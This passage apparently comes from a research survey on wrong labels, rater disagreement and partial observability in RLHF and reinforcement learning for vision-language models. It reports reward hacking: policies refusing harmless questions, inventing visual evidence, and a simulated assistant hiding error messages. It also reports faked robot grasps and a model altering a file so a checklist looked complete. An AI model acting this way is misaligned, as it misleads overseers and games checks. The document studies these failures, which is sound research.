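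Most models trained with up to 30% wrong answers performed about as well as with correct answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did clearly worse on those subjects once half of the answers were wrong, as did a Qwen model on the graph puzzles.

Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to what the models had learned beforehand. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising them. Its reasoning often failed to support its final answer. The team then trained a small Llama model further on mathematical text, followed by worked solutions. After that, it also improved when 70% of the answers were wrong. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning was much less effective.

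### Wrong answers that a model can produce

A wrong label doesn't always change a model. If none of the model's attempts matches the label, they all earn zero reward, so GRPO doesn't favor any of them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a label inactive. A wrong label is active if the model can produce the same wrong answer, because training then rewards that answer.

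They compared inactive and active labels using a small Qwen model and 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were text that the model was very unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics tests.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
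| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model still learned from the remaining problems when 90% of the labels were inactive, but it ended up worse than before training when 90% were active. At 50% and 70%, the two kinds had similar effects, except on tests in other subjects, where active labels were clearly worse.

Yang and colleagues also found that the model's most frequent answer to a mislabelled problem often became correct early in training, because the model was learning from the correctly labelled problems. They therefore replace a stored label with the model's most frequent answer if that answer has stayed the same and has made up a growing share of the model's attempts. With half of the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active labels and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones.

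Zhu and Kang's results with random answers seem to contradict the idea that inactive labels do little harm. When they replaced every answer with a random one, such as a whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model became worse than before training. One likely reason is that it had no correct labels to learn from. It could also sometimes match a random label by chance, and training would strongly reinforce that guess. If one attempt in a group of 16 matches the label, standard GRPO gives it a weight of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26.

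### Wrong labels for images

In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with images. They trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to find a described item in a screenshot and to name the breed of a cat or dog. They made the wrong labels by moving the target box to a random place that didn't overlap the correct box, or by choosing another breed at random.

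| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy at finding screen items | Accuracy at naming breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| 0% | 82.2% | 70.7% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 54.7% |

The model still improved at naming breeds when 80% of the labels were wrong. With 37 breeds, each wrong label appeared on only about 2% of a given breed's photographs, so the correct label, at 20%, was still by far the most common.

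Xu and colleagues also changed the training to encourage varied answers first and confident ones later. With half the labels wrong, this raised accuracy on screenshots from 76.2% to 80.2%. It made almost no difference for breeds (68.5% and 68.4%).

### Why the results differ

| Study | Source of the wrong labels | How the researchers knew they were wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | A model's wrong answers | Repeated checks by models and people | Steady loss, from 1.5% with a tenth of labels wrong |
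| Zhu and Kang, database queries | People's mistakes | Two people corrected each example | Loss of 5.7% to 12.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most frequent wrong answer | Comparison with stored answers | Little loss up to 30% in most settings |
| Yang and colleagues, active labels | Wrong answers the model had just given | Comparison with stored answers | Collapse at 90% |
| Xu and colleagues | Random boxes and breeds | Wrong by construction | Gradual loss, with gains even at 80% |

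Part of the conflict comes from the teams' different baselines. Zhu and Kang emphasise the loss relative to training on correct answers, while Rahman and colleagues also ask whether a model still improves on its starting point. The same model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than if it had been trained on correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math models improve a great deal with almost any training, so a loss of a few percent can look small beside a gain of 20 or 30 points, but it would still matter to someone deciding whether to pay for better labels.

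How the wrong answers were checked may explain some of the rest. Rahman and colleagues took wrong answers from the model itself, as Shao and colleagues had. If 16.4% of Rahman's supposedly wrong answers were also correct, a key described as 30% wrong would be about 25% wrong, and one described as 70% wrong would be about 59% wrong. The tolerance would then be less impressive, but it would still exist.

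Results also depend on the model and the task. Rahman and colleagues found large differences between model families under the same conditions, and Qwen lost its advantage on graph puzzles, which it had probably seen less of in its earlier training. A vision-language model that has seen few X-rays may behave more like Llama on mathematics than like Qwen. This is an inference, since none of the four studies trained a model on medical images.

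### Yes-or-no findings

The high tolerance in some of these experiments can't carry over to a question with only two answers. If the question is whether a film shows a nodule, every wrong label is active, because it is an answer the model can easily give, and there is only one wrong answer for each film. If a share n of the labels is wrong at random, the right answer gets an average reward of 1 − n and the wrong answer gets n. With 30% wrong labels, the right answer's average reward is still higher by 0.4. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and at 70%, training favours the wrong answer.

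Radiologists rarely mislabel anywhere near half of all films, but they miss faint nodules much more often than obvious ones, so their errors aren't random. Suppose 200 of 10,000 films show a certain kind of faint nodule, and radiologists report it on only 40% of those films. If they make no other mistakes, the answer key has 120 wrong labels. The table compares these errors with 120 wrong labels spread at random over all the films.

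| | Missed faint nodules | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among all 10,000 films | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Wrong labels among the 200 films | 60% | about 1.2% |
| Average reward for "nodule" on the 200 films | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Average reward for "no nodule" on the 200 films | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both keys are 98.8% correct. If the model can recognise this kind of nodule, the random errors would do little harm, but the radiologists' misses would teach it to answer "no nodule" every time it saw one. A classifier trained on the same labels could still score these films above healthy ones, as with faint retinal lesions, but a policy rewarded only when its yes or no matches the key has no such score.

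Zhu and Kang's work on database queries is probably the closest experimental evidence, because people's mistakes tend to follow patterns too. But 62% of those examples needed correcting, so the experiment can't show how much harm a few concentrated errors would do. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same X-rays, once with labels from the original reports and once with labels from a panel that had also seen CT scans, and compare the results on faint findings.

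The existing remedies are unlikely to correct misses of this kind. Correcting for an overall error rate of 1.2% would barely change the rewards on the 200 films, where 60% of the labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues' method needs the model's most frequent answer to become correct during training, and their mathematical argument for it assumes that the model is initially more likely to be right than wrong. A model trained on radiologists' reports may already leave out faint nodules. Its most frequent answer would then be "no nodule", and the method could replace the 80 correct labels with wrong ones.

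## Everyday photographs in vision-language reward data

Everyday photographs, like medical images, can leave annotators unsure of what they show. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test for vision-language reward models that includes many everyday photographs. In pilot rounds, some annotators questioned whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, and the photograph didn't clearly show which.

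### Water or oil?

Each of the test's 5,211 items has a question about an image and two responses, one better than the other. A reward model passes an item if it ranks the better response higher. For long descriptions and similar answers, three annotators each decided whether the two responses were correct and which was better.

After the pilot, the team told annotators to focus on objective errors and to look for major mistakes and omissions, such as a serious misreading of the image. The share of correctness judgements on which all three annotators agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. The team settled the remaining disagreements by majority vote, but dropped a comparison of two responses if all three annotators gave different answers or most of them saw no difference.

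The improvement was clearer criteria. Two annotators who both see a dark puddle may disagree about whether one doubtful detail makes a long description incorrect. They apply different thresholds for error, and a rule about major errors can settle the disagreement without anyone looking at the photograph again.

Some of the rise in agreement may be due to chance, because a rule to overlook small errors makes "correct" a more common answer. The rule about omissions would have had the opposite effect.

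The test lost cases that the image doesn't settle. Suppose one response says that the liquid is water, and another says that it could be water or oil. The second is better, but annotators looking for major errors may see no important difference, so the pair is dropped. Without such pairs, the test can't measure whether a reward model prefers justified doubt to a guess. The same problem arises when some developers leave uncertain findings out of X-ray labels. Dropping these pairs may be acceptable in a test, where a disputed item could unfairly count against a model. It would matter more in training data, because the reward model would have no examples of justified doubt to learn from.

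The test does reward doubt in 508 items about people. One asks whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the better response is "unclear". Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, chose the better response in 94.5% of these items, while a small Llama model did so in 20.9%. The developers could decide in advance that a person's appearance doesn't reveal their wealth, but people may disagree about whether the photograph of the liquid shows enough to identify it.

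### Guidelines that assume a true answer

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected data for training rather than testing. More than 50 annotators judged models' responses to about 30,000 questions on images and videos, producing 120,000 comparison pairs. They rated how faithful each response was to the image on a five-point scale from "severely inaccurate" to "highly accurate". A response counts as accurate if its descriptions match "the true answer". The scale has no rating for a claim that the image neither supports nor rules out.

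Annotators could still recognise when an image didn't contain the answer to a question. In one example, several models answered such a question anyway. The human annotators noticed and supplied a correct response, while GPT-4o, acting as an annotator, favoured an answer close to its own interpretation. Human correction works here if people agree that the information is missing.

Yasunaga and colleagues dropped ties, whereas the *MM-RLHF* annotators turned them into clear contrasts. If all the responses were good, an annotator wrote a version with a deliberate error, and if all were bad, the annotator wrote a correct one. For example, if "water" and "oil" seemed equally good, an annotator might add a response saying that the floor was dry. A reward model could learn from this that there is a puddle, but not that its contents are uncertain.

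Automatic judges also tend to favour answers that say more than the image shows. In an example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the name of a park. One answer says that the image doesn't show the name, and the other gives an invented name, supposedly written on a bench. The judge preferred the second answer, although when the researchers asked the same model directly, it correctly said that the name wasn't visible.

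On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 85.3% of pairs when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. Removing the image lowered its overall accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. Accuracy rose to 75.8% when the judge first corrected both answers against the image and then compared them with the corrected version.

Models that answer questions themselves have a similar weakness. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), four models almost never chose an explicit "unknown" option, even after the researchers removed the image.

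### Reward models that barely need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested whether reward models learn to judge images or only the wording of responses. They trained a vision-language reward model separately on three public datasets, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They then repeated training, testing, or both without the images. The table shows average accuracy on familiar data, meaning new pairs from the dataset the model had trained on.

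| Training | Testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 91.4% |
| Without images | Without images | 90.1% |
| Without images | With images | 90.0% |
| With images | Without images | 88.5% |

A model that had never received an image was therefore almost as accurate as one that always had. This was partly because of how people had built the datasets. In POVID, one of the datasets, the worse response is a good answer with errors inserted. The errors often come with descriptive details that the question didn't ask for, so a reward model can learn to mark down such details without checking them against the photograph. *MM-RLHF* also inserts errors, in its case to break ties, which could leave similar clues, but Li and colleagues didn't test that dataset.

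Response length was another clue, though not the main one. When the researchers balanced the lengths of the better and worse responses, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly.

The shortcuts worked much less well on unfamiliar data. When the team tested each model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on new POVID pairs but 47.8% on one of the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

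To test whether shortcuts were the cause, Li and colleagues divided the unfamiliar pairs according to whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. That gap is probably too large to be explained by harder pairs or wrong labels alone, though both may contribute.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

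The proposed remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and uses it to decide how much each pair counts:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss)

Each loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the preferred response. Suppose the main model gives it 0.7 in each of two pairs. In the first pair, the text-only model gives it 0.95, so wording alone predicts the choice and the weight is about 0.13. In the second, the text-only model gives it only 0.3 and the weight is about 0.77, so this pair counts about six times as much. The developers discard the text-only model after training.

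Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The remedy also helped when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers. On one test, answers picked by a standard reward model scored 39.9, below the 43.4 for answers without selection. Answers picked by a reward model with the remedy scored 44.5.

Disputed labels could weaken the remedy. If raters choose between "water" and "oil" almost at random, neither model can predict the label. Both losses will then be about equal, giving the pair a weight of about 0.5, four times that of the pair whose label can be predicted from the wording. The method therefore gives more weight to pairs that need the image, but also to pairs whose labels are arbitrary. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and their datasets don't include several people's votes on each pair.

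### Policies that make up visual evidence

A policy can also learn a text shortcut directly. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a vision-language model on images and another on the same images with a caption in each prompt. The answers could be read from the captions, and the copy trained with them soon earned nearly full marks for accuracy in training. When the researchers tested both copies with only the image, the copy trained with captions had improved by 0.120 and the other by 0.323.

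Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the reward itself is faulty. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model then judged whether each response was an example of hacking. Yao and colleagues describe three kinds:

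- **Decision hacking:** the policy refuses harmless questions because refusing tends to earn more.
- **Evidence hacking:** the policy mentions objects or makes up visual details to look as if it has used the image. In one example, it gives the right answer about a chart but supports it with invented evidence.
- **Reward-form hacking:** the policy repeats whatever template scores best, regardless of the question.

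They compared three automatic rewards. The first depended mainly on whether the policy refused, the second added points for words that matched a reference answer, and the third also gave points for naming objects from a list of the image's contents. The table shows the share of responses that the judge called hacking. The smallest model, "2B", has 2 billion parameters, and the largest, "32B", has 32 billion.

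| Reward | 2B, clear cases | 2B, ambiguous cases added | 32B, clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6% | 48.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% | 11.9% |
| Plus keyword check of visual evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% | 14.1% |

Adding the keyword check made hacking slightly more common. A policy could satisfy the check by naming objects without using them in its reasoning. In a separate test on charts, a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. This is plausible, but the two tests differed in task as well as checker, and the team used the same model to check the evidence during training and as its judge.

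The results for ambiguous cases don't show the effect of rater disagreement, because a model sorted the questions by risk and the ambiguity was about whether to answer, rather than what the image showed. The first reward also gave 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and only 0.5 for answering it, so the scoring itself caused some of the extra hacking. Hacking still increased under the second reward, which favoured answering, so the extra points for refusing can't fully explain the increase.

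### Does disagreement make shortcuts worse?

If raters can't tell what a photograph shows, they may choose the response that sounds more detailed or confident. Wording could then predict their votes better than the image does.

Suppose the correct response is also the more detailed one in half of all pairs. A rater who can see the answer votes for the correct response. The table shows what happens if the other raters choose the more detailed response or guess.

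| Votes for | 80% see the answer, others choose detail | 20% see the answer, others choose detail | 20% see the answer, others guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct response | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| The more detailed response | 60% | 90% | 50% |

In the middle column, a reward model could predict 90% of the votes without the image. In the last column, raters are correct just as often, but detail doesn't predict their votes. So, given enough data, random disagreement would weaken what the reward model learns from the image without making wording a better predictor of votes. The shortcut appears when uncertain raters rely on the same feature of the text.

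With limited data, even random errors may favour shortcuts. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyses simple classifiers that can memorise examples they can't otherwise fit. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and a shortcut is right about 90% of them. With correct labels, a classifier that uses the shortcut must memorise 100 exceptions, and one that uses the real feature doesn't need to memorise any. If a random 25% of the labels are wrong, the first must memorise 300 examples and the second 250. The difference falls from 100 examples to 50, so the classifier is more likely to use a shortcut that is easier to learn than the real feature.

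Qiao and Low's experiments on artificial data supported this, but their results on real photographs were less clear. In one set of photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. When they made 10% of the training labels wrong, a standard classifier's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 86.7% to 61.4%. But methods that should resist both the wrong labels and the shortcut of relying on the background did no better overall. Qiao and Low suspect that shortcuts are less of a problem in practice than in their theory.

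None of these experiments tests the hypothesis about raters. Qiao and Low trained classifiers with artificial label errors, and Yao and colleagues used automatic rewards. Li and colleagues studied datasets built from GPT-4V's judgements, inserted errors and human corrections. Li and colleagues' results do, however, show that shortcuts don't require disagreement, since POVID had some of the strongest shortcuts and its labels came from how the researchers built the pairs, not from a vote.

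In a direct test, several raters would compare the same pairs of responses, some seeing a sharp photograph and others a blurred copy. Researchers could then train one reward model on each set of votes, using the sharp photographs for both, and measure how much accuracy each model lost when the image was removed. They could train a third model on the sharp-photograph votes, with random errors added until those votes were as inaccurate as the blurred-photograph votes. Comparing it with the model trained on the blurred-photograph votes would show whether the raters' reliance on wording had an effect beyond adding errors.

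## The robot hand that seemed to hold the ball

When raters have to guess what a blurred photograph shows, some of them will probably disagree, which developers can notice. But raters who all watch the same misleading video may agree with each other, so developers may not notice the problem. The best-known example comes from an early project that OpenAI ran with DeepMind on training neural networks with human preferences.

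OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF. A person compared pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour, and the software selected further pairs where its prediction of the person's choice was least certain. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The full paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also covers Atari games and simulated walking.

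In another task, a robot had to grasp an object, but the policy learned to hold the hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI gives no figures for agreement between evaluators. But the evaluators' mistake came from the camera angle, so other people watching the same clip would probably have made it too.

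### Rewarding what raters believe

Lang and colleagues analysed this kind of failure in a paper for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. They assume that the rater sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest:

1. The policy acts, and something happens. The hand may or may not grasp the ball.
2. The rater gets an observation, such as a video from one camera.
3. The rater forms a belief, which is a probability for each thing that could have happened.
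4. The rater values the attempt at its average value under that belief.
5. When comparing two attempts, the rater chooses between these averages according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

Ordinary RLHF assumes raters saw everything. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model will recover the values from step 4, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the policy. Training then favours whatever raters believe is good.

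Lang and colleagues generously assume that raters all want the same thing and weigh their beliefs consistently. They expect the problems with real people to be at least as bad.

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. When the video shows the hand over the ball, raters are 90% sure it is a grasp, so they score the attempt 0.9. An honest attempt succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails visibly. Its true value is 0.7, but its average score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A faked grasp always puts the hand over the ball in the video, so it scores 0.9 although its true value is 0.

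More suspicious raters wouldn't solve this problem on their own. If they were only 10% sure that the hand held the ball, a fake grasp would score 0.1 on average and a real attempt 0.07. The fake scores higher at any level of belief above zero because it produces the right view every time, while a real attempt does so only 70% of the time.

The raters' 90% belief could have been correct at first. If about 7% of early attempts were fakes, nine in ten clips of the hand over the ball would show a real grasp. The belief becomes wrong as training makes fakes more common. Lang and colleagues note that raters who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give it the right score on average, but they consider such raters unrealistic.

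A penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which is usual for language models, would slow the change. If 1% of attempts are fakes at the start, the best policy under the penalty fakes about 13% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.1, and about 69% of the time when β is 0.05.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each attempt. The overestimation error is the amount by which the raters' value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging over all of a policy's attempts gives these figures for the example:

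| | Honest attempts | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.70 | 0 |
| Value according to raters | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Average overestimation error | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average underestimation error | 0.07 | 0 |

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error and raters value it more highly. It shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

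Faking meets both definitions here, which is a little odd because overjustification is meant to describe a policy that wastes effort on proving it has done well. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Faking proves nothing, and its underestimation error is zero only because there are no real successes left to undervalue.

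As a third strategy, the hand could grasp the ball and then turn it towards the camera. This would remove all doubt about whether the hand is holding the ball, but the hand would drop it more often, so only 60% of attempts would succeed.

| Strategy | True value | Score if raters are 90% sure | Score if raters are 50% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Fake | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
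| Grasp and show | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When raters are only 50% sure, showing the ball does better than both alternatives. This is overjustification without deceptive inflation, and it lowers true value by 0.1 instead of 0.7. Suspicion can therefore help if the policy can prove a real success in a way that a fake can't imitate.

The main theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the one that raters value most. It has three conditions:

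- The same events always produce the same observation.
- The truly best policy is not also among those that raters value most.
- The policy that raters value most is not also among the truly best.

Under these conditions, the policy that raters value most must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the raters' value minus the true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that raters prefer increases the raters' value and reduces the true value. The difference between them therefore grows, so either overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. If overestimation rose, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because the raters' value also rose. If underestimation fell, the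 policy meets the definition of overjustification, because the true value also fell.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and it concerns the best possible policies, which real training may not reach. Lang and colleagues show that DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, has the same problem.

They also tested the theory in two small simulations of an assistant that installs software. A simulated rater could see only a log. In the first simulation, the assistant could hide error messages, and it did so if the rater was too ready to assume that a log without errors meant nothing had been hidden. In the second, a successful installation normally left no message, and a rater who was too suspicious of a missing message caused the assistant to fill the log with unwanted details. The points at which the assistant changed its behaviour matched the theory exactly in the first simulation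 and with four exceptions in the second.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists several later cases like that of the robot hand. In one experiment, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete. In another, models misled people who lacked the time or expertise to check the models' answers and programs.

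### More raters, or another camera

In a hypothetical example, ten raters watch 100 clips from the same camera and answer whether the hand has grasped the ball. The hand only appears to grasp the ball in 50 clips, really grasps it in 35 and visibly fails in 15. If each rater says yes whenever a grasp looks likely, all ten will say yes to 85 clips and no to 15. Kappa is then 1, its highest possible value, but half of the labels are wrong. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that raters make their errors independently, would estimate every rater's error rate as zero.

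A hundred raters would give the same answers. If they gave scores instead, the average for a fake would still be 0.9. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) prove a similar result for a learning system that has to estimate a hidden state. More comparisons shrink one part of the error in the learned reward, but they can't remove the part that comes from wrong estimates of the hidden state. The theorem is about the system's beliefs rather than the raters', so it supports the argument only by analogy.

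Experts reading ordinary medical images also share errors, as the dermatologists who mistook melanomas for moles did. But unlike a melanoma, a policy in training changes in response to what raters overlook, because training makes whatever they overvalue more common. The proportion of wrong labels can therefore rise during training while the raters still agree perfectly.

A second camera at the side would show the gap between the hand and the ball. Raters who saw both views would score a fake grasp 0 and honest attempts 0.7 on average, so training would favour honest attempts.

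The result depends on how developers combine the two views. Suppose nine raters watch the front camera and one watches the side camera. They vote nine to one that each fake is a grasp, so the majority label is still wrong. Averaging the scores doesn't help either, since a fake gets 0.81 and an honest attempt about 0.64. The raters' disagreement would be a useful warning, but a developer who kept only the majority label would discard it.

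*PRISM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. A vision-language model checks each attempt at a simulated robot task from several camera positions, and the attempt earns a reward only if every view looks right. One good view of the gap is therefore enough to reject a fake, but a single mistaken "no" also rejects a real success. Several cameras are harder to arrange around a real robot, so there the team uses one camera that also measures depth. OpenAI's white lines similarly added depth information to the existing view.

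There is some direct evidence that extra views help. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested a model that judges whether a robot has completed, partly completed or failed a task, using 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. The model was right 83.9% of the time with one view and 92.8% with several, a difference of 16 attempts. The paper attributes the gap to objects that are hidden in one view and visible in another. The judge was a model, but an object hidden from the camera would also be hidden from a human annotator.

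A second source of information is useful only if it distinguishes success from failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated attempts that a robot's automatic check had marked as successful, some wrongly. Such false successes enter training data as good examples. A detector that used only the robot's measurements of its own movements could find some of them, but it relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would be too noisy to pick up.

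Even with two good cameras, a policy might learn to do whatever looks right on both instead of learning to grasp the ball. As long as the cameras expose every fake, this policy could behave identically to one that had learned to grasp it. The two would differ only later, for example if one camera broke.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for AI systems that answer questions. Training that depends only on a system's behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because the system may have learned to predict which answers the evaluator will accept. Such training can still produce an honest system, and better instruments still help by letting evaluators check more of the answers directly.

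### What an X-ray can hide

A chest X-ray also flattens the chest into a single picture taken from one angle, so the heart or a rib can hide a small nodule much as the hand hid the gap. A second X-ray from the side may reveal the nodule, and on a CT scan the heart no longer covers it.

If ten radiologists read the first film and all report no nodule, their agreement shows only that they can't see one on the film. The lung could still contain one. In the earlier example, four of the ten readers overlooked a patch but could see it once someone pointed to it. Here, nobody can point to anything, so discussion wouldn't change the answer.

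The radiologists may know this and hold sensible beliefs. Suppose 5% of patients with a film like this have a hidden nodule, and a report scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Radiologists with only the film would give "no nodule" an expected score of 0.95 and "nodule" 0.05.

Suppose a model learns to recognise these nodules from signs too faint for a person to see. The radiologists would still value its correct report at 0.05, so training on their judgements would teach it to write "no nodule". Their judgements would change if they could see the CT scan. This is an inference from Lang and colleagues' analysis. Their experiments involved no medical images, but the reasoning is the same as for the robot hand.

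### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers can't add a camera, they might be able to correct for the raters' beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest treating praise for a faked grasp as praise for what the rater thinks happened. The rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, so the praise is evidence that grasping is good.

This requires more than knowing the beliefs. Suppose the developers know that raters are 90% sure of a grasp when the hand is over the ball, and set the value of a visible failure at 0. The raters' score of 0.9 then gives one equation:

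0.9 × value of a grasp + 0.1 × value of a fake = 0.9

The true values, 1 for a grasp and 0 for a fake, fit this equation, but so do 0.8 and 1.8. A policy trained on the second pair would still fake grasps, and no amount of feedback on the same view can rule that pair out.

The developers could add clips from a slightly different angle, which leave raters only 50% sure. If raters score these clips at 0.5, there is a second equation:

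0.5 × value of a grasp + 0.5 × value of a fake = 0.5

The only solution to both is 1 for a grasp and 0 for a fake. The developers have recovered the true values even though no rater was sure they had seen a grasp.

Lang and colleagues prove the general version. They write the raters' beliefs as a matrix B, with one row for each observation and one column for each course of events. A second matrix, Γ, adds up the rewards along each course of events. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct B, the feedback determines the true values only up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity:

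ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

This is the set of changes to the values that some reward function could produce (im Γ) and that leave every average under the raters' beliefs unchanged (ker B). If the only such change is zero, developers can recover the true values, up to the constant. Otherwise, some wrong values fit the feedback perfectly. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a policy trained on such values could be even worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

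Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four versions of the software simulation. Ordinary training found the truly best policy in none of them, and the corrected training found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid error messages because the feedback left the values ambiguous. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

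The developers' estimate of the raters' beliefs will never be exact. A further theorem shows that, if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values. How small the errors must be depends on how much the beliefs differ between observations. Suppose the two camera angles leave raters 90% and 85% sure of a grasp, and they score the clips at 0.9 and 0.85. If the developers mistake the 90% for 84%, the two equations give a value of 0.1 for a grasp and 5.1 for a fake. The same mistake would cause much smaller errors if the angles left raters 90% and 50% sure.

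### Later work on raters' beliefs

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, because nobody watching a robot assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. The rater's score is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they care about it.

One of their examples is a person who evaluates code and cares about four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. The person reviews four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that they don't notice. Their feedback contains no information about how they feel about security flaws, so a reward function that favours flaws would fit it perfectly.

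Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw that the person does notice, removes the ambiguity. The person still overlooks the first flaw, but their reaction to the second shows how much they dislike flaws in general. Developers who know about both flaws, and which one the person noticed, can work out what the person would have thought of the first. With the robot hand, it could be enough for raters to recognise a few fakes.

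Specifying a rater's beliefs by hand is hardly practical for complicated tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* and argue that the approach doesn't carry over to open-ended work in ordinary language. Lang and Forré's partial answer is that the developers' model of the rater doesn't have to be exact, as long as it can represent the rater's true values and feedback and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested the idea.

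*RLHS* (2025) instead argues that the problem comes from raters' uncertainty in general, including about what will happen next, and proposes showing them simulated consequences before they judge. A rater who watched the robot try to lift the ball would soon see whether the hand had been holding it. The method depends on the simulation predicting consequences accurately, which is easier for lifting a ball than for treating a patient.

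Correcting for raters' beliefs also requires information that the raters lack. A simulator tracks whether the hand is touching the ball, so the training system can score a faked grasp as a fake. For an X-ray, somebody would have to find out which patients had the hidden nodule, for example from CT scans. Developers who had a scan for every patient could use the scans as the reference standard instead. If they had scans for only some patients, they could use those to estimate how often radiologists' beliefs about similar films are wrong. But a correction based on the film alone couldn't identify which of two patients with identical films had the nodule.

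## Options for a disputed label in a feedback pipeline

Developers rarely have a CT scan for every disputed X-ray, so they usually have to decide how to handle the label using only the readers' answers. The right choice depends partly on why they asked for those answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters and argues that developers often mix them without noticing.

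### Three roles for a rater

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. If a rater gets a case wrong in the designers' eyes, the designers can simply overrule the answer.
- **Evidence:** raters know or notice something that the designers don't. Their answers are reasons to believe something, either about a fact (is this dosage right?) or about a community's views (would most people find this offensive?).
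- **Authority:** raters represent the public and have some right to decide. Their answers count because of who they are, even if no outside standard makes the answers correct.

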